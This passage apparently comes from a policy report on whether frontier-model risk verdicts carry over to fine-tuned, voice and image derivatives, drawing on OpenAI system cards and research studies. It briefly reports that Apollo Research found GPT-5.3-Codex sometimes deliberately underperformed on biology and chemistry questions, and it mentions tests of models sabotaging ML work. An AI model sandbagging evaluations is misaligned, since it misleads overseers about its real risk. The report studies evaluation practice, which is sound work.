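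Google uses almost the same phrase about undermining the justification, but it requires a capability increase, which OpenAI treats in this document as only one possible cause. A voice feature or a connection to email could undermine the verdict by giving an unchanged model a new route to harm, the subject of the third premise in the argument for reuse.

OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary in any of these situations:

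- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update;
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under Appendix 2.2 of the Code.

Exempting a model that will soon be replaced saves the company paperwork, but the coming replacement is no evidence about the present model's risk. The exemption for unchanged capabilities leaves out the integrations that OpenAI had just named as a possible source of risk. That exemption probably applies only to the six-monthly review. If so, the general duty still covers an integration that makes a model more dangerous. The "similarly safe or safer" exemption comes closest of the three to letting one model inherit another's verdict, because it excuses a developer based on a comparison between models. That comparison needs evidence about safeguards as well as capability,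 since a model can be less safe than another without being more capable.

SB 53 instead gives legal force to companies' own definitions of a significant change. The California law, which took effect in January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026). In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, was alleging that OpenAI had broken its commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. But a company that makes fewer commitments has fewer it can violate, and OpenAI had dropped its general commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models nine months before the law took effect. OpenAI now designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53, so a promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework may be harder to enforce.

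The Californian law also sets a much lower bar for catastrophe than the Preparedness Framework does, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Despite this lower bar, in the legal document OpenAI describes the middle of the three risk tiers for biology in the same words as the Preparedness Framework's High threshold. A verdict inherited under one document will therefore usually carry over to the other, including any mistake in it.

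### Voice, browsing and images under each rule

The entries below apply each rule to three models derived from a text model with a recent catastrophic-risk verdict. The first adds speech input and output but no new knowledge. The second has been trained further to search the web and act on what it finds. The third can also generate images. The entries reflect the most natural reading of each rule and are not rulings by the companies.

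| Rule | Voice | Browsing fine-tune | Image output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Test if speech may make the model more persuasive | Test if the training brings a non-trivial gain | Test if a tracked danger may have risen |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Usually none if the parent is below High; otherwise check whether the safeguards still fit | None if the parent is below High, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain | As for voice |
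| Google, version 3.1 | No full assessment unless speech is a meaningful new capability | Full assessment if the gain is material and could undermine the justification | As for voice |
| OpenAI, for the EU | Assess and update the report if the feature materially raises risk | Assess and update the report if the new capabilities undermine the justification | As for voice |

The browsing model is the easiest case, because training for a skill tends to raise scores, and a large enough rise requires a new assessment under every rule. The rules differ in when a developer must check for a rise. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI would have had to check. Under version 2, if the parent is below High, it has to check only if someone already has a reason to suspect a gain. Google has to check, but can use general benchmarks alone.

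The rules differ more on voice. In 2023 OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk, so adding speech alone could have triggered a test, but OpenAI no longer tracks it. Under version 2, if the parent is rated High, its Safeguards Report must list the ways harm could come about, and a report written for typed requests may not cover spoken ones. Even then, OpenAI expects to reuse most of its protections and writes that the majority of deployments may need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing. Google's two conditions probably wouldn't require a new assessment of the same voice model, so any new check would come from the separate assessment of residual risk.

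The GPT-4o image generator is a precedent for image output. OpenAI launched it while the 2023 rule applied, so it presumably judged that image generation did not change any tracked danger more than trivially. Three weeks later, OpenAI named "significant new features" as a possible reason for a new assessment. The image generator was surely such a feature, but OpenAI could have argued that its report on GPT-4o's capabilities still applied, so the new wording would probably not have changed the outcome.

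All these rules are partly circular, because the developer must judge whether a test would give a different result before deciding whether to run it. Running light tests on every derivative would avoid this problem, and both companies have such tests. OpenAI developed its automated evaluations partly because it was releasing models more often, but it requires them only for models that the framework already covers. It adds in its legal document that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. Google's light-weight tests are also optional.

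### A duty to test and a duty to publish

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires testing for every deployment it covers, but OpenAI promises to publish results only for "major deployments", a term the framework does not define. OpenAI could therefore be required to test a fine-tuned product without having promised to publish the results, and outsiders could not tell whether it had done the testing.

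OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report the same week it adopted version 2, saying the model was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of recent, powerful models. A company that publishes no report may still have run tests.

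A published report does not prove that the developer ran any tests. OpenAI's European undertaking requires the company to complete a risk assessment before it updates a model report. Where a rule requires only publication, a developer could comply with a document like the March 2025 addendum on the image generator, in which OpenAI stated that it had run no new catastrophic-risk tests.

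## Fine-tuned products whose verdicts were tested again

OpenAI has several times run new catastrophic-risk tests on a product that it trained from an earlier model or built closely around one. These products include deep research and ChatGPT agent, which search the web and carry out long tasks for a user, and the Codex models, which write and repair software. The test results can be used to check premise 2, that a derivative has no more threshold-relevant capability than its parent.

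| Product | Nearest earlier model | What OpenAI added | Level after the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, February 2025 | Early version of o3 | Training in web research; a browser and a code tool | Medium in all four categories of the time |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | o3 | Visual browser, terminal, access to users' files | High in biology; below High in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
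| GPT-5-Codex, September 2025 | GPT-5 | Training on coding tasks | Below High in cybersecurity |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Earlier Codex models | Training to keep working through very long tasks | Below High in cybersecurity |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Training on coding tasks | Below High in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 | The strengths of both, in one model | High in cybersecurity; below High in AI self-improvement |

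OpenAI promises to publish results only for major deployments, so these products are not a random sample, and an ordinary fine-tune probably gains less than they did.

### Deep research and the answers it found online

OpenAI's deep research answers a question by searching the web in many steps and writing a report. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the model behind it as an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that was optimised for browsing. OpenAI trained it to search, click, read files and run calculations using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards its good attempts.

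OpenAI released deep research, an early version of o3 trained in web research, in February 2025, two months before o3. It therefore had no published verdict on o3 to rely on. It compared deep research with older models such as o1 and GPT-4o, and gave no scores for the early o3 before its training in web research. In April 2025, OpenAI placed o3 below High in all three categories it then tracked.

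Under the rules at the time, OpenAI rated deep research Medium in cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level. It had rated o3-mini Low shortly before. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. OpenAI ran these and other tests with browsing off and then on, which is close to an experiment on the effect of a tool. The figures below give the share of hacking challenges that deep research solved at least once in twelve attempts.

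| Test | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 82% | 92% |
| Hacking challenges, university level | 55% | 91% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 47% | 70% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | 27% | 28% |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how, multiple choice | 68% | 72% |
| Hazardous knowledge in biology, multiple choice | 87% | 90% |
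| Repairing real software | 68% | 68% |
| Machine-learning competitions | 11% | 11% |

The model scored much higher on hacking challenges with browsing, but OpenAI concluded that the gain was primarily contamination, meaning that the model had looked up answers instead of working them out, which an attacker facing a new target could not do. The challenges were public, and in many attempts the model had come across a published solution or a strong hint. When OpenAI removed those attempts, the success rate of a single try fell from 56.8 percent to 39 percent at university level and from 29.6 percent to 17.7 percent at professional level. These lower rates were within the margin of error of the results without browsing. The correction is rough, since the model might have solved some of the discarded challenges unaided.

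In biology, browsing helped modestly. It raised the model's score by four points on the know-how questions, and it also raised the score on a set of 350 virology questions. OpenAI had never published either set, so the model found useful information rather than the answers themselves.

The larger gain appeared even with the browser off, when deep research solved nearly three times as many university-level hacking challenges as o1. Part of the difference may come from the test itself, because OpenAI took o1's score from a slightly older set of challenges. The rest could come from the stronger base model, the training in web research, or both. Without a score for the parent model before that training, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed.

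### ChatGPT agent and the sum of small gains

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a model in the same family as o3 that combines deep research with Operator, an earlier product that clicks through websites in a remote browser. The agent also has a terminal for running code and can connect to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI reran its tests in all three tracked categories and used o3 as the main comparison.

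The additions made almost no difference in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so o3's verdicts in those categories would have been correct for the agent too. The agent did slightly better than o3 on university-level hacking challenges and slightly worse on the other two levels. In a cyber range, a simulated network where a model has to carry out a whole attack, neither model reached the goal, with or without hints. The agent was also no better than o3 at software engineering or AI research.

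In biology, the agent scored higher than the other models on correcting laboratory protocols, but remained below the median of 42 percent among 19 scientists with PhDs. It did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. OpenAI had previously published a protocol score of 43 percent for the parent model, o3, just above the scientists' median. Filtering out more contaminated answers later lowered that score to below the median, although the model itself had not changed.

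The agent's clearest advantage over o3 came in tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. With a 15 percent chance of success on each question, o3's average, the agent would get four or more right about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model in the comparison. On tasks where searching and comparing many sources did not help, SecureBio found the agent roughly level with o3.

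While SecureBio was running two other biology tests in the same assessment, the agent stopped working through long chains of searches and code and began answering after a single step of about fifteen seconds. Its scores fell below o3's. The samples were tiny and the comparison was unplanned, but the result is consistent with the agent's advantage coming from tool use rather than new biological knowledge.

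OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They judged it close to a specialist at answering knowledge questions but weaker at carrying out tasks itself. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. A less experienced user would still need practical skills, and the agent made errors that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

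OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, because earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, as it had written in February. Each recent gain looked minor by itself, but together such gains could move a model across the threshold.

A developer that asked only whether the agent was materially more capable than o3 might well have answered no and let the agent inherit o3's verdict of below High. OpenAI reached a different result because it considered how close o3 already was to the threshold. It no longer regarded that margin as wide enough to absorb a small gain in capability. The precaution doesn't prove that the agent was High or that o3's verdict was false for it.

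### Codex models and cyberattack

The Codex line began in May 2025 with codex-1, a version of o3 trained for software engineering. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) compares GPT-5-Codex with codex-1 on refusing to write malware and ignoring malicious instructions hidden in code or web pages. Both models had nearly perfect scores. These tests measure safeguards, so they don't show whether either model was better at hacking than its parent.

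OpenAI carried over GPT-5's High biology rating and safeguards to GPT-5-Codex and reported no new biology tests. It did test cybersecurity again and found "significant improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges and the cyber range, but the Safety Advisory Group kept the model's rating below High. OpenAI published no scores. It said the additional training data emphasised a human-like coding style to make the model more usable, a description that gives little reason to expect better hacking.

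Two months later, OpenAI still placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but predicted that a model would soon cross the threshold. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), on GPT-5.2-Codex, repeated the prediction. OpenAI treated the next model in the line, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High.

OpenAI tested four of these models on the same eleven cyber-range scenarios and added four new scenarios in February 2026. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in sixteen attempts.

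| Model | Passed, of the 11 older scenarios | Passed, of all 15 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 7 | Not run on the four new ones |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 12 |

GPT-5.2-Codex is a version of GPT-5.2 that OpenAI optimised for coding, so the second and third rows are the closest thing here to a comparison between a parent and its derivative. The Codex model solved one more scenario than GPT-5.2, by a route that OpenAI had not intended. It also did better at replicating research papers, but the two models scored the same on reproducing code changes by OpenAI's engineers and about the same on one test of laboratory troubleshooting. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, tested both on sabotaging machine-learning work, and the Codex model scored 0.66 out of 1 against its parent's 0.75. Fine-tuning for code seems to have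 changed this model's dangerous capabilities only slightly, and it did not always increase them.

The first two rows are a problem for a developer that treats a newer general model's capabilities as an upper limit on what its fine-tuned products can do. GPT-5.2-thinking came out after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but passed two fewer scenarios, so a verdict on the newer model would have understated what the older coding model could do in a simulated network.

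### Why GPT-5.3-Codex was treated as High

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI uses three tests as warning signs: professional capture-the-flag challenges, the cyber range, and CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications. It considers strong results on all three necessary but not sufficient for High.

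OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three. OpenAI was not certain that the model had High capability but said it could not rule it out. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was less guarded in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

The published comparisons with GPT-5.2-Codex are uneven. Three of the rows below come from Irregular, an outside security laboratory.

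| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Level | Level |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range, 15 scenarios | 53% | 80% |
| Irregular: attacks on simulated networks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

On CVE-Bench, OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so a difference of three percentage points is about three of the 102 attempts, which chance could easily produce. In December, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach the threshold on this test because High requires more consistency. If the threshold and that older model's score have stayed the same, the threshold is above 87 percent and no higher than 90. In that case, about three successes separated a fail from a pass on one of the three warning signs.

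The cyber range provides better evidence of a real gain. GPT-5.3-Codex passed three scenarios that no earlier model had passed. In one, it had to detect that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, figure out how it worked and exploit it. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI's testers gave them the necessary memory addresses, but GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded without them. It failed only one scenario that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed, and this does not indicate a decline, because OpenAI had since closed the unintended route the older model used.

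Irregular's results weaken the case for a large, general gain in capability. GPT-5.2-thinking scored 100 percent on the network attacks and 80 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, better than GPT-5.3-Codex on both, although Irregular tested the two models with different software. Neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor GPT-5.2-Codex solved any challenge in another set, which tests planning multi-stage attacks. GPT-5.3-Codex seems to improve on GPT-5.2-Codex mainly in completing long operations, which is close to what OpenAI trains its coding agents to do.

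In AI self-improvement, the new model scored about the same as GPT-5.2-Codex or slightly lower, and OpenAI could rule out a High rating. In biology, OpenAI already treated both models as High, and they performed similarly on most tests. Applying the older model's verdict to the new one would have been reasonable in these two categories but a mistake in the third.

### The worst-case study of an open-weight model

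In August 2025, before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if someone fine-tuned it maliciously. Its researchers fine-tuned versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack, then compared them with open and closed models on threat tests. The fine-tuned versions scored below o3 overall in both fields. OpenAI concluded that even these versions did not reach High, though they might slightly increase the biological capability already available from open-weight models.

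A worst-case result like this supports reusing the verdict for later fine-tunes of gpt-oss-120b, but it isn't evidence about stronger parent models. In biology, the comparison was with o3, and a month earlier OpenAI had described its models before ChatGPT agent as on the cusp of High. A score below o3's may therefore leave only a narrow margin below the High threshold.

### Telling the causes apart

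A derivative can receive a higher risk level than its parent for at least four reasons: it has new tools, it was trained further, testers drew out more of its abilities, or the developer became more cautious. Readers can use the published numbers to tell some of these reasons apart.

The effect of tools is the easiest to isolate, because a tester can switch a tool off without changing the model. OpenAI did this with deep research and found small gains in biology. In hacking, it found no gain distinguishable from chance after it removed contaminated attempts. The agent's results on literature questions suggest that tools matter more when a task is mostly finding and combining sources. These findings come from 2025 models, and a model that uses a browser or terminal better would presumably gain more from having one.

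The effect of further training is harder to assess, because it requires scoring the same model before and after under the same conditions. The closest comparison in OpenAI's cards is between GPT-5.2-thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex. But OpenAI attributes part of the Codex model's strength in hacking tests to compaction, which lets a model keep working coherently after filling its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. Compaction depends partly on training and partly on the software around the model, so its effect can't be attributed wholly to either. GPT-5.3-Codex is even harder to assess, because OpenAI describes it as combining two earlier models and does not say how it was made.

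Differences in elicitation can create an apparent gain or loss in capability. On the multiple-choice test of laboratory know-how, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2-Codex did so 0.1 percent of the time. This lowers the parent's score, so the coding model looks better at biology, though it may not know more. OpenAI says it counts such refusals as successes when it decides internally whether a model has crossed a threshold. Apollo also found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about biology or chemistry, which would make a derivative look weaker than it is.

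Changes in the test can distort a comparison just as much. In July 2025, OpenAI replaced many of its capture-the-flag challenges with harder ones, on which models scored roughly 30 to 50 percent lower. It reran o3 on the new set, since comparing ChatGPT agent with o3's old results would have shown a steep fall in hacking ability that never took place. Irregular's figures show the same problem on a smaller scale. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 79 percent on network attacks in December and 68 percent when Irregular reran its challenges in February. That 11-point shift for one model makes GPT-5.3-Codex's 18-point lead seem less certain.

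Much of the change in biology came from a change in the decision rule. ChatGPT agent scored only slightly higher than o3, and no higher on some tests, but OpenAI began to count small gains together and to act before it had proof. The rule looks more stable in cybersecurity. OpenAI described the same three tests and reasoning for GPT-5.2-Codex in December and GPT-5.3-Codex in February, while the scores changed. But OpenAI publishes neither the thresholds nor the group's deliberations, so the rule could have changed without outsiders knowing.

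### From fine-tunes to voice and images

The gains in these cases tended to appear where the new training or tools resembled the tasks in the threat test. Web tools helped the agent answer literature questions but barely improved its hacking. Training on code was associated with better cyberattack results, at least for GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, but biology results changed little. A developer that fine-tunes a model for programming therefore has good reason to repeat the cyberattack tests. An inherited biology verdict is easier to defend if the parent model was well below the threshold.

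A run of unchanged verdicts is weak evidence that the next one will hold. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI tested four of these products for cyberattack capability and rated each below High. Reusing the previous verdict would have been right for those four but wrong in February. A verdict has only a few possible levels, so capability can rise for months without changing it.

Scores in these cases rose mainly because the new training resembled the threat tests or because the developer added tools. Training in speech or image generation doesn't resemble any of these tests, so without added tools it would not raise scores in either way. This is a fair reason to expect premise 2 to hold for a plain voice feature, but it is indirect, because OpenAI did not compare any of these models before and after training in speech or image generation.

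The cases provide even less evidence about premise 3, that the new channel adds no new way to cause harm. OpenAI and its outside testers graded written answers and actions on a computer, so even identical scores for the parent and derivative would not show whether a spoken answer or a diagram helps a novice more than a written answer does.

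## Whether images, speech and video change what a model can help someone do

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on text, speech and images together, but in 2024 it ran nearly all of the model's Preparedness tests in text. The GPT-4o system card describes the biology, cyberattack and autonomy tests as tests of the model's text capabilities. Persuasion was the only category that OpenAI also tested in audio. A footnote in the card says that most of the tests focus on "text and vision", but the chapter on the tests describes none built around images.

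Text was a sensible choice for the cyberattack and autonomy tests, where a microphone would add nothing. In the cyberattack tests, GPT-4o attempted 172 capture-the-flag challenges using security tools on a computer without a graphical display. The autonomy tasks included loading an open-source model onto a rented server. In biology, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. Participants did not carry out experiments, so the study could not measure what a voice or a camera adds to laboratory work.

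OpenAI tested GPT-4o on written knowledge questions, including some on virology and computer security, that it had converted into synthetic speech in different voices. The test compared the model's performance across voices but did not compare speech with text. GPT-4o did marginally worse with a varied set of 27 voices than with OpenAI's standard ones, but the difference was not significant.

GPT-4o beat its predecessor on 21 of 22 written evaluations of clinical knowledge. OpenAI had seen the model's refusals carry over from text to audio, but it wrote that future work would have to test whether the results on these evaluations would too. It is equally uncertain whether results on the written biology tests behind the catastrophic-risk verdict carry over to audio.

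### The same questions in speech and in text

Researchers have since given models the same reasoning questions in text and in speech, and models usually do worse in speech. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted five written tests into 2,931 spoken questions. They dropped questions that needed a diagram or required the listener to remember too much, and reworded the rest so that they could be spoken. They then compared the answers of 12 voice systems with those of text models. The figures below are percentages of correct answers for three OpenAI models, with GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting.

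| Test | GPT-5, text | GPT-4o, text | GPT-realtime, speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 74.8 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Hard web research | 12.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.2 | 21.7 | 13.0 |
| Tracking details in long documents | 80.8 | 12.2 | 9.3 |
| Short factual questions | 48.3 | 37.5 | 27.4 |
| Average | 51.7 | 16.5 | 11.3 |

GPT-realtime scored 40.4 points below GPT-5 on average, but GPT-4o, which also answered in text, scored 35.2 points below GPT-5. Most of the gap therefore reflects the difference between a stronger and a weaker model. Even the remaining 5.2 points may overstate the effect of speech, because both text models could search the web and GPT-realtime apparently could not. The researchers deliberately chose strong text models as their baseline, and they say the study cannot isolate the effect of modality.

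For premise 2, it doesn't matter why a voice product is weaker than its parent, but the reason affects how long the verdict will last. If speech itself made reasoning difficult, future voice products would probably be weaker than their parents too, but if companies have merely been using smaller or faster models for voice, the gap could close with the next release.

The researchers think voice systems score lower because they have to start talking almost at once and cannot take their words back, whereas a text model can work through a draft before it answers. They gave one open model, Audio Flamingo 3, about 15 seconds to respond instead of 2, and its average score fell slightly, from 1.7 to 1.5 percent. This is weak evidence that time doesn't help, since the model could barely answer the questions either way. In a more informative experiment, GPT-5 did the reasoning and a second model turned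 its work into speech. The combination scored 59.1 percent in mathematics, 15.7 points below GPT-5 alone but almost ten times GPT-realtime's score. The second model sometimes introduced contradictions, so a strong reasoner does lose some accuracy when it answers aloud, but far less than the comparison with GPT-realtime suggests.

Other researchers have compared speech and text within a single model, so differences in strength between models don't affect the comparison. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026), all four speech models scored lower on spoken questions than on the same questions in writing. The size of the gap depends on the task. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had an average gap of 3.1 percent on easier tests and 19.7 percent on tests that need more reasoning. A model the researchers designed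 to narrow the gap had an average gap of 0.7 percent on the easier tests.

In *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026), most of the gap between speech and text came from one puzzle, which requires tracking several people's statements to work out who is lying. Two models scored at chance when they heard the puzzle, although they solved up to 91.6 percent of the written versions. Without that puzzle, one model did 1.9 points better in speech than in text, and the other's gap shrank from 13.1 points to 3.9. Prompting the models to list the people involved recovered 16.4 and 24.4 points on the puzzle. Part of the apparent weakness was therefore a failure of elicitation, so a developer that tested a voice model with plain prompts could underestimate its abilities.

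Training can also close the gap, and it may change the model's other abilities. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that raised one open model's accuracy on spoken questions to 79.8 percent, above its 78.4 percent on written questions before the training. Its accuracy on written questions also rose, to 83.8 percent. These were general reasoning tests rather than threat tests, but a developer cannot assume that training a model for speech affects only how it processes and produces speech.

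### Whether newer voice models have caught up

OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-2 as the company's first voice model with "GPT-5-class reasoning". At its high reasoning setting, the model scored 15.2 percent higher than GPT-Realtime-1.5 on Big Bench Audio, the audio reasoning test on which Flash Live reached 95.9 percent. Google DeepMind lists GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 81.1 percent, so GPT-Realtime-2 should score about 93 percent if OpenAI meant a relative increase, or about 96 percent if it meant percentage points.

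Such scores leave little room for improvement on Big Bench Audio, but they do not prove that voice has caught up with text. The older GPT-Realtime scored 83.3 percent on Big Bench Audio in Google DeepMind's chart, while GPT-realtime averaged only 11.3 percent on the harder questions that Lin, Hu and colleagues used. On Audio MultiChallenge, which tests long spoken conversations, Flash Live had the highest score of the seven entries in Google DeepMind's comparison, at only 36.1 percent. Voice models have clearly become better at reasoning, and the gap with text has probably narrowed, but neither company published text scores on the same questions.

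GPT-Realtime-2 has five reasoning settings, from minimal to extra high, and uses low unless a customer chooses another. A test at the default setting would miss what someone trying to extract dangerous help could get by choosing the highest setting and waiting longer for a response.

### What a picture adds in the laboratory

Speech mostly carries words that a user could have typed, but a picture can carry information that the user doesn't know how to put into words. For example, a novice whose cells look wrong may not know which feature of them to describe, and can give the model a photograph instead.

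SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test comes close to measuring this kind of help. Virologists wrote the questions from problems they had met in their own laboratories, and each asks what went wrong with an experiment or what to do next. SecureBio left out the most hazardous material. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 221 of the 322 questions contain an image and the rest are text only. Virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions matched to their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test. In April 2026, SecureBio gave the full test to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 percent and became the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outperform every expert who had taken it.

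The overall scores can be used to calculate a minimum score on the image questions. Even if GPT-5.5 had answered all 101 text-only questions correctly, it would have needed to get about 66 of the 221 image questions right, or 30 percent, to reach 52.0 percent overall. The same calculation gives o3 at least 18 percent. The true figures are almost certainly higher, because neither model is likely to have answered every text-only question correctly.

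Some developers run only the text questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 107 of the 279 questions in a revised version of the test, leaves out the rest because they require images, and warns readers not to treat the score as a result on the full benchmark. Experts scored 21.1 percent on those 107 questions, close to their average on the original full test, so the text-only questions do not seem to be much easier for people. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) likewise uses only the 101 text-only questions from the original version. This is a fair way to test a model that takes only text. But if a developer later adds a camera feature and carries over the earlier verdict, it is relying on a test from which it removed most of the questions, including all those that require images.

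A correct answer to an image question doesn't prove that the model used the image, since the text alone may be enough to answer it. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a test built from figures in biology papers, checked for this by removing the images from 300 multiple-choice questions. Two small models scored 13.7 percent without the images, slightly below the 16.7 percent expected from guessing, but the researchers found that the image's contribution varied from model to model. With the images, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.3 percent. A developer could run the virology questions with and without their images to estimate how much image input adds.

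Other evidence suggests that models still read images of laboratory results poorly. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 tasks that require reading a gel, a culture plate, a plot or a similar image. The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, were right only 26.5 percent of the time, and each solved fewer than 17 percent of the tasks on all three attempts. Between 83 and 93 percent of each model's errors came from misreading the image, for example by miscounting cells or choosing the wrong band, and few came from mistakes about the science. Lau and colleagues work at Handshake AI, which recruited the experts through its own network, but they kept only tasks on which independent experts agreed about the answer.

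These results are compatible with the high scores on the virology test. *VIALS* often requires an exact count or measurement, whereas the virology questions ask for a diagnosis or a next step. A model that can't count the colonies on a plate may still recognise that the plate is contaminated. In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o often made mistakes with complex figures and misread scientific terms. SecureBio's experts later showed GPT-5.5 two figures from an unpublished study, and it interpreted both correctly. Two figures are a tiny sample, but models have plausibly become better at interpreting them.

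Current models can therefore probably help a novice recognise a common failure from a photograph, but they are unreliable when success depends on a precise reading. Lau and colleagues add that a wrong answer may still sound fluent and scientifically plausible. An expert might notice the mistake, but a novice would often follow the advice and ruin the experiment. This limits how much photographs help novices, who need the help most.

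### Live guidance at the bench

A photograph helps only if the user notices a problem and asks about it, whereas a system that watches continuously can point out a mistake before the user notices it. Two research groups have built such systems for ordinary laboratory work.

In *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a headset called APEX in a cleanroom where people make tiny electronic devices. Some novices wore the headset, which tracked what they were doing and displayed the next step, while others had only the operating manuals. Those with only manuals often failed to finish or did steps in the wrong order. On an etching machine, the novices with APEX were as productive as a typical experienced user. They also coated a surface with a thin film whose thickness was within the target range on the first attempt.

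This result doesn't isolate the effect of the camera. The novices without APEX had no AI help, so typed advice from the same models might have closed part of the gap. APEX also drew on recordings of experts performing each step, which an ordinary chatbot with a camera would not have. Several of the researchers are affiliated with the company UltraReality Technology.

The other system, LabOS, guides people through biology experiments with smart glasses. Cong, Smerkous and colleagues (2025), in *LabOS*, first gave general models videos of real experiments and asked them to reconstruct the procedure or find mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at reconstruction, scoring 2.86 out of 5, and the leading models scored only about 2 at finding mistakes. The group then fine-tuned an open vision model on laboratory videos. The largest version detected errors with more than 90 percent accuracy and beat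 GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on every measure the group used.

The LabOS model is a reason for caution about premise 2, because training on laboratory video prepares a model to give help close to the kind that a biology verdict assesses. Fine-tuning a model to supervise experiments could make it much more useful for hands-on lab work without teaching it any new biology, and written tests might not detect the change.

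How much LabOS helps people is less certain. In Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*, Le Cong, one of the project's leaders, said that junior scientists with a week of LabOS training got results he could not tell apart from those of experts. The article does not give the number of participants. Kourosh Darvish, a scientist at the University of Toronto who was not involved, called the direction promising but stressed the need for common validation standards.

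Text alone can help novices with some procedures. The Scientist's *CRISPR-GPT Turns Novice Scientists into Gene Editing Experts* describes a text-based assistant, also developed under Cong and his colleague Mengdi Wang. People new to gene editing used it to achieve up to 90 percent efficiency on their first attempt. But Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in which access to general AI models brought no statistically significant gain on the main measure. Researchers would have to give one group typed advice and another group live guidance from the same model to find out what a camera adds.

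Generated video is the weakest of the new modalities so far. *LabInstruct* (2026) tested how well eight video models produce instructions for laboratory procedures. The videos often kept the scene and objects consistent but missed, reordered or obscured necessary actions, and longer procedures were especially difficult. The researchers concluded that such videos are unreliable as standalone instruction. Still images are stronger, judging by the expert review of ChatGPT Images 2.0.

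### Knowledge in the model and help for the user

A written test can measure much of what a model knows. But to help someone with lab work, the model must also understand their problem, and they must carry out its advice. Adding images, speech or video can help with both, even if the model knows less than its parent.

In the invented example below, a developer's voice-and-camera product answers a laboratory problem correctly 45 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the parent model. The last column multiplies the three chances, assuming for simplicity that they are independent.

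| User and product | Model knows the answer | Model understands the problem | User carries out the advice | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice typing to the parent | 60% | 30% | 50% | 9% |
| Novice using voice and camera | 45% | 50% | 70% | 16% |
| Expert typing to the parent | 60% | 90% | 90% | 49% |
| Expert using voice and camera | 45% | 90% | 90% | 36% |

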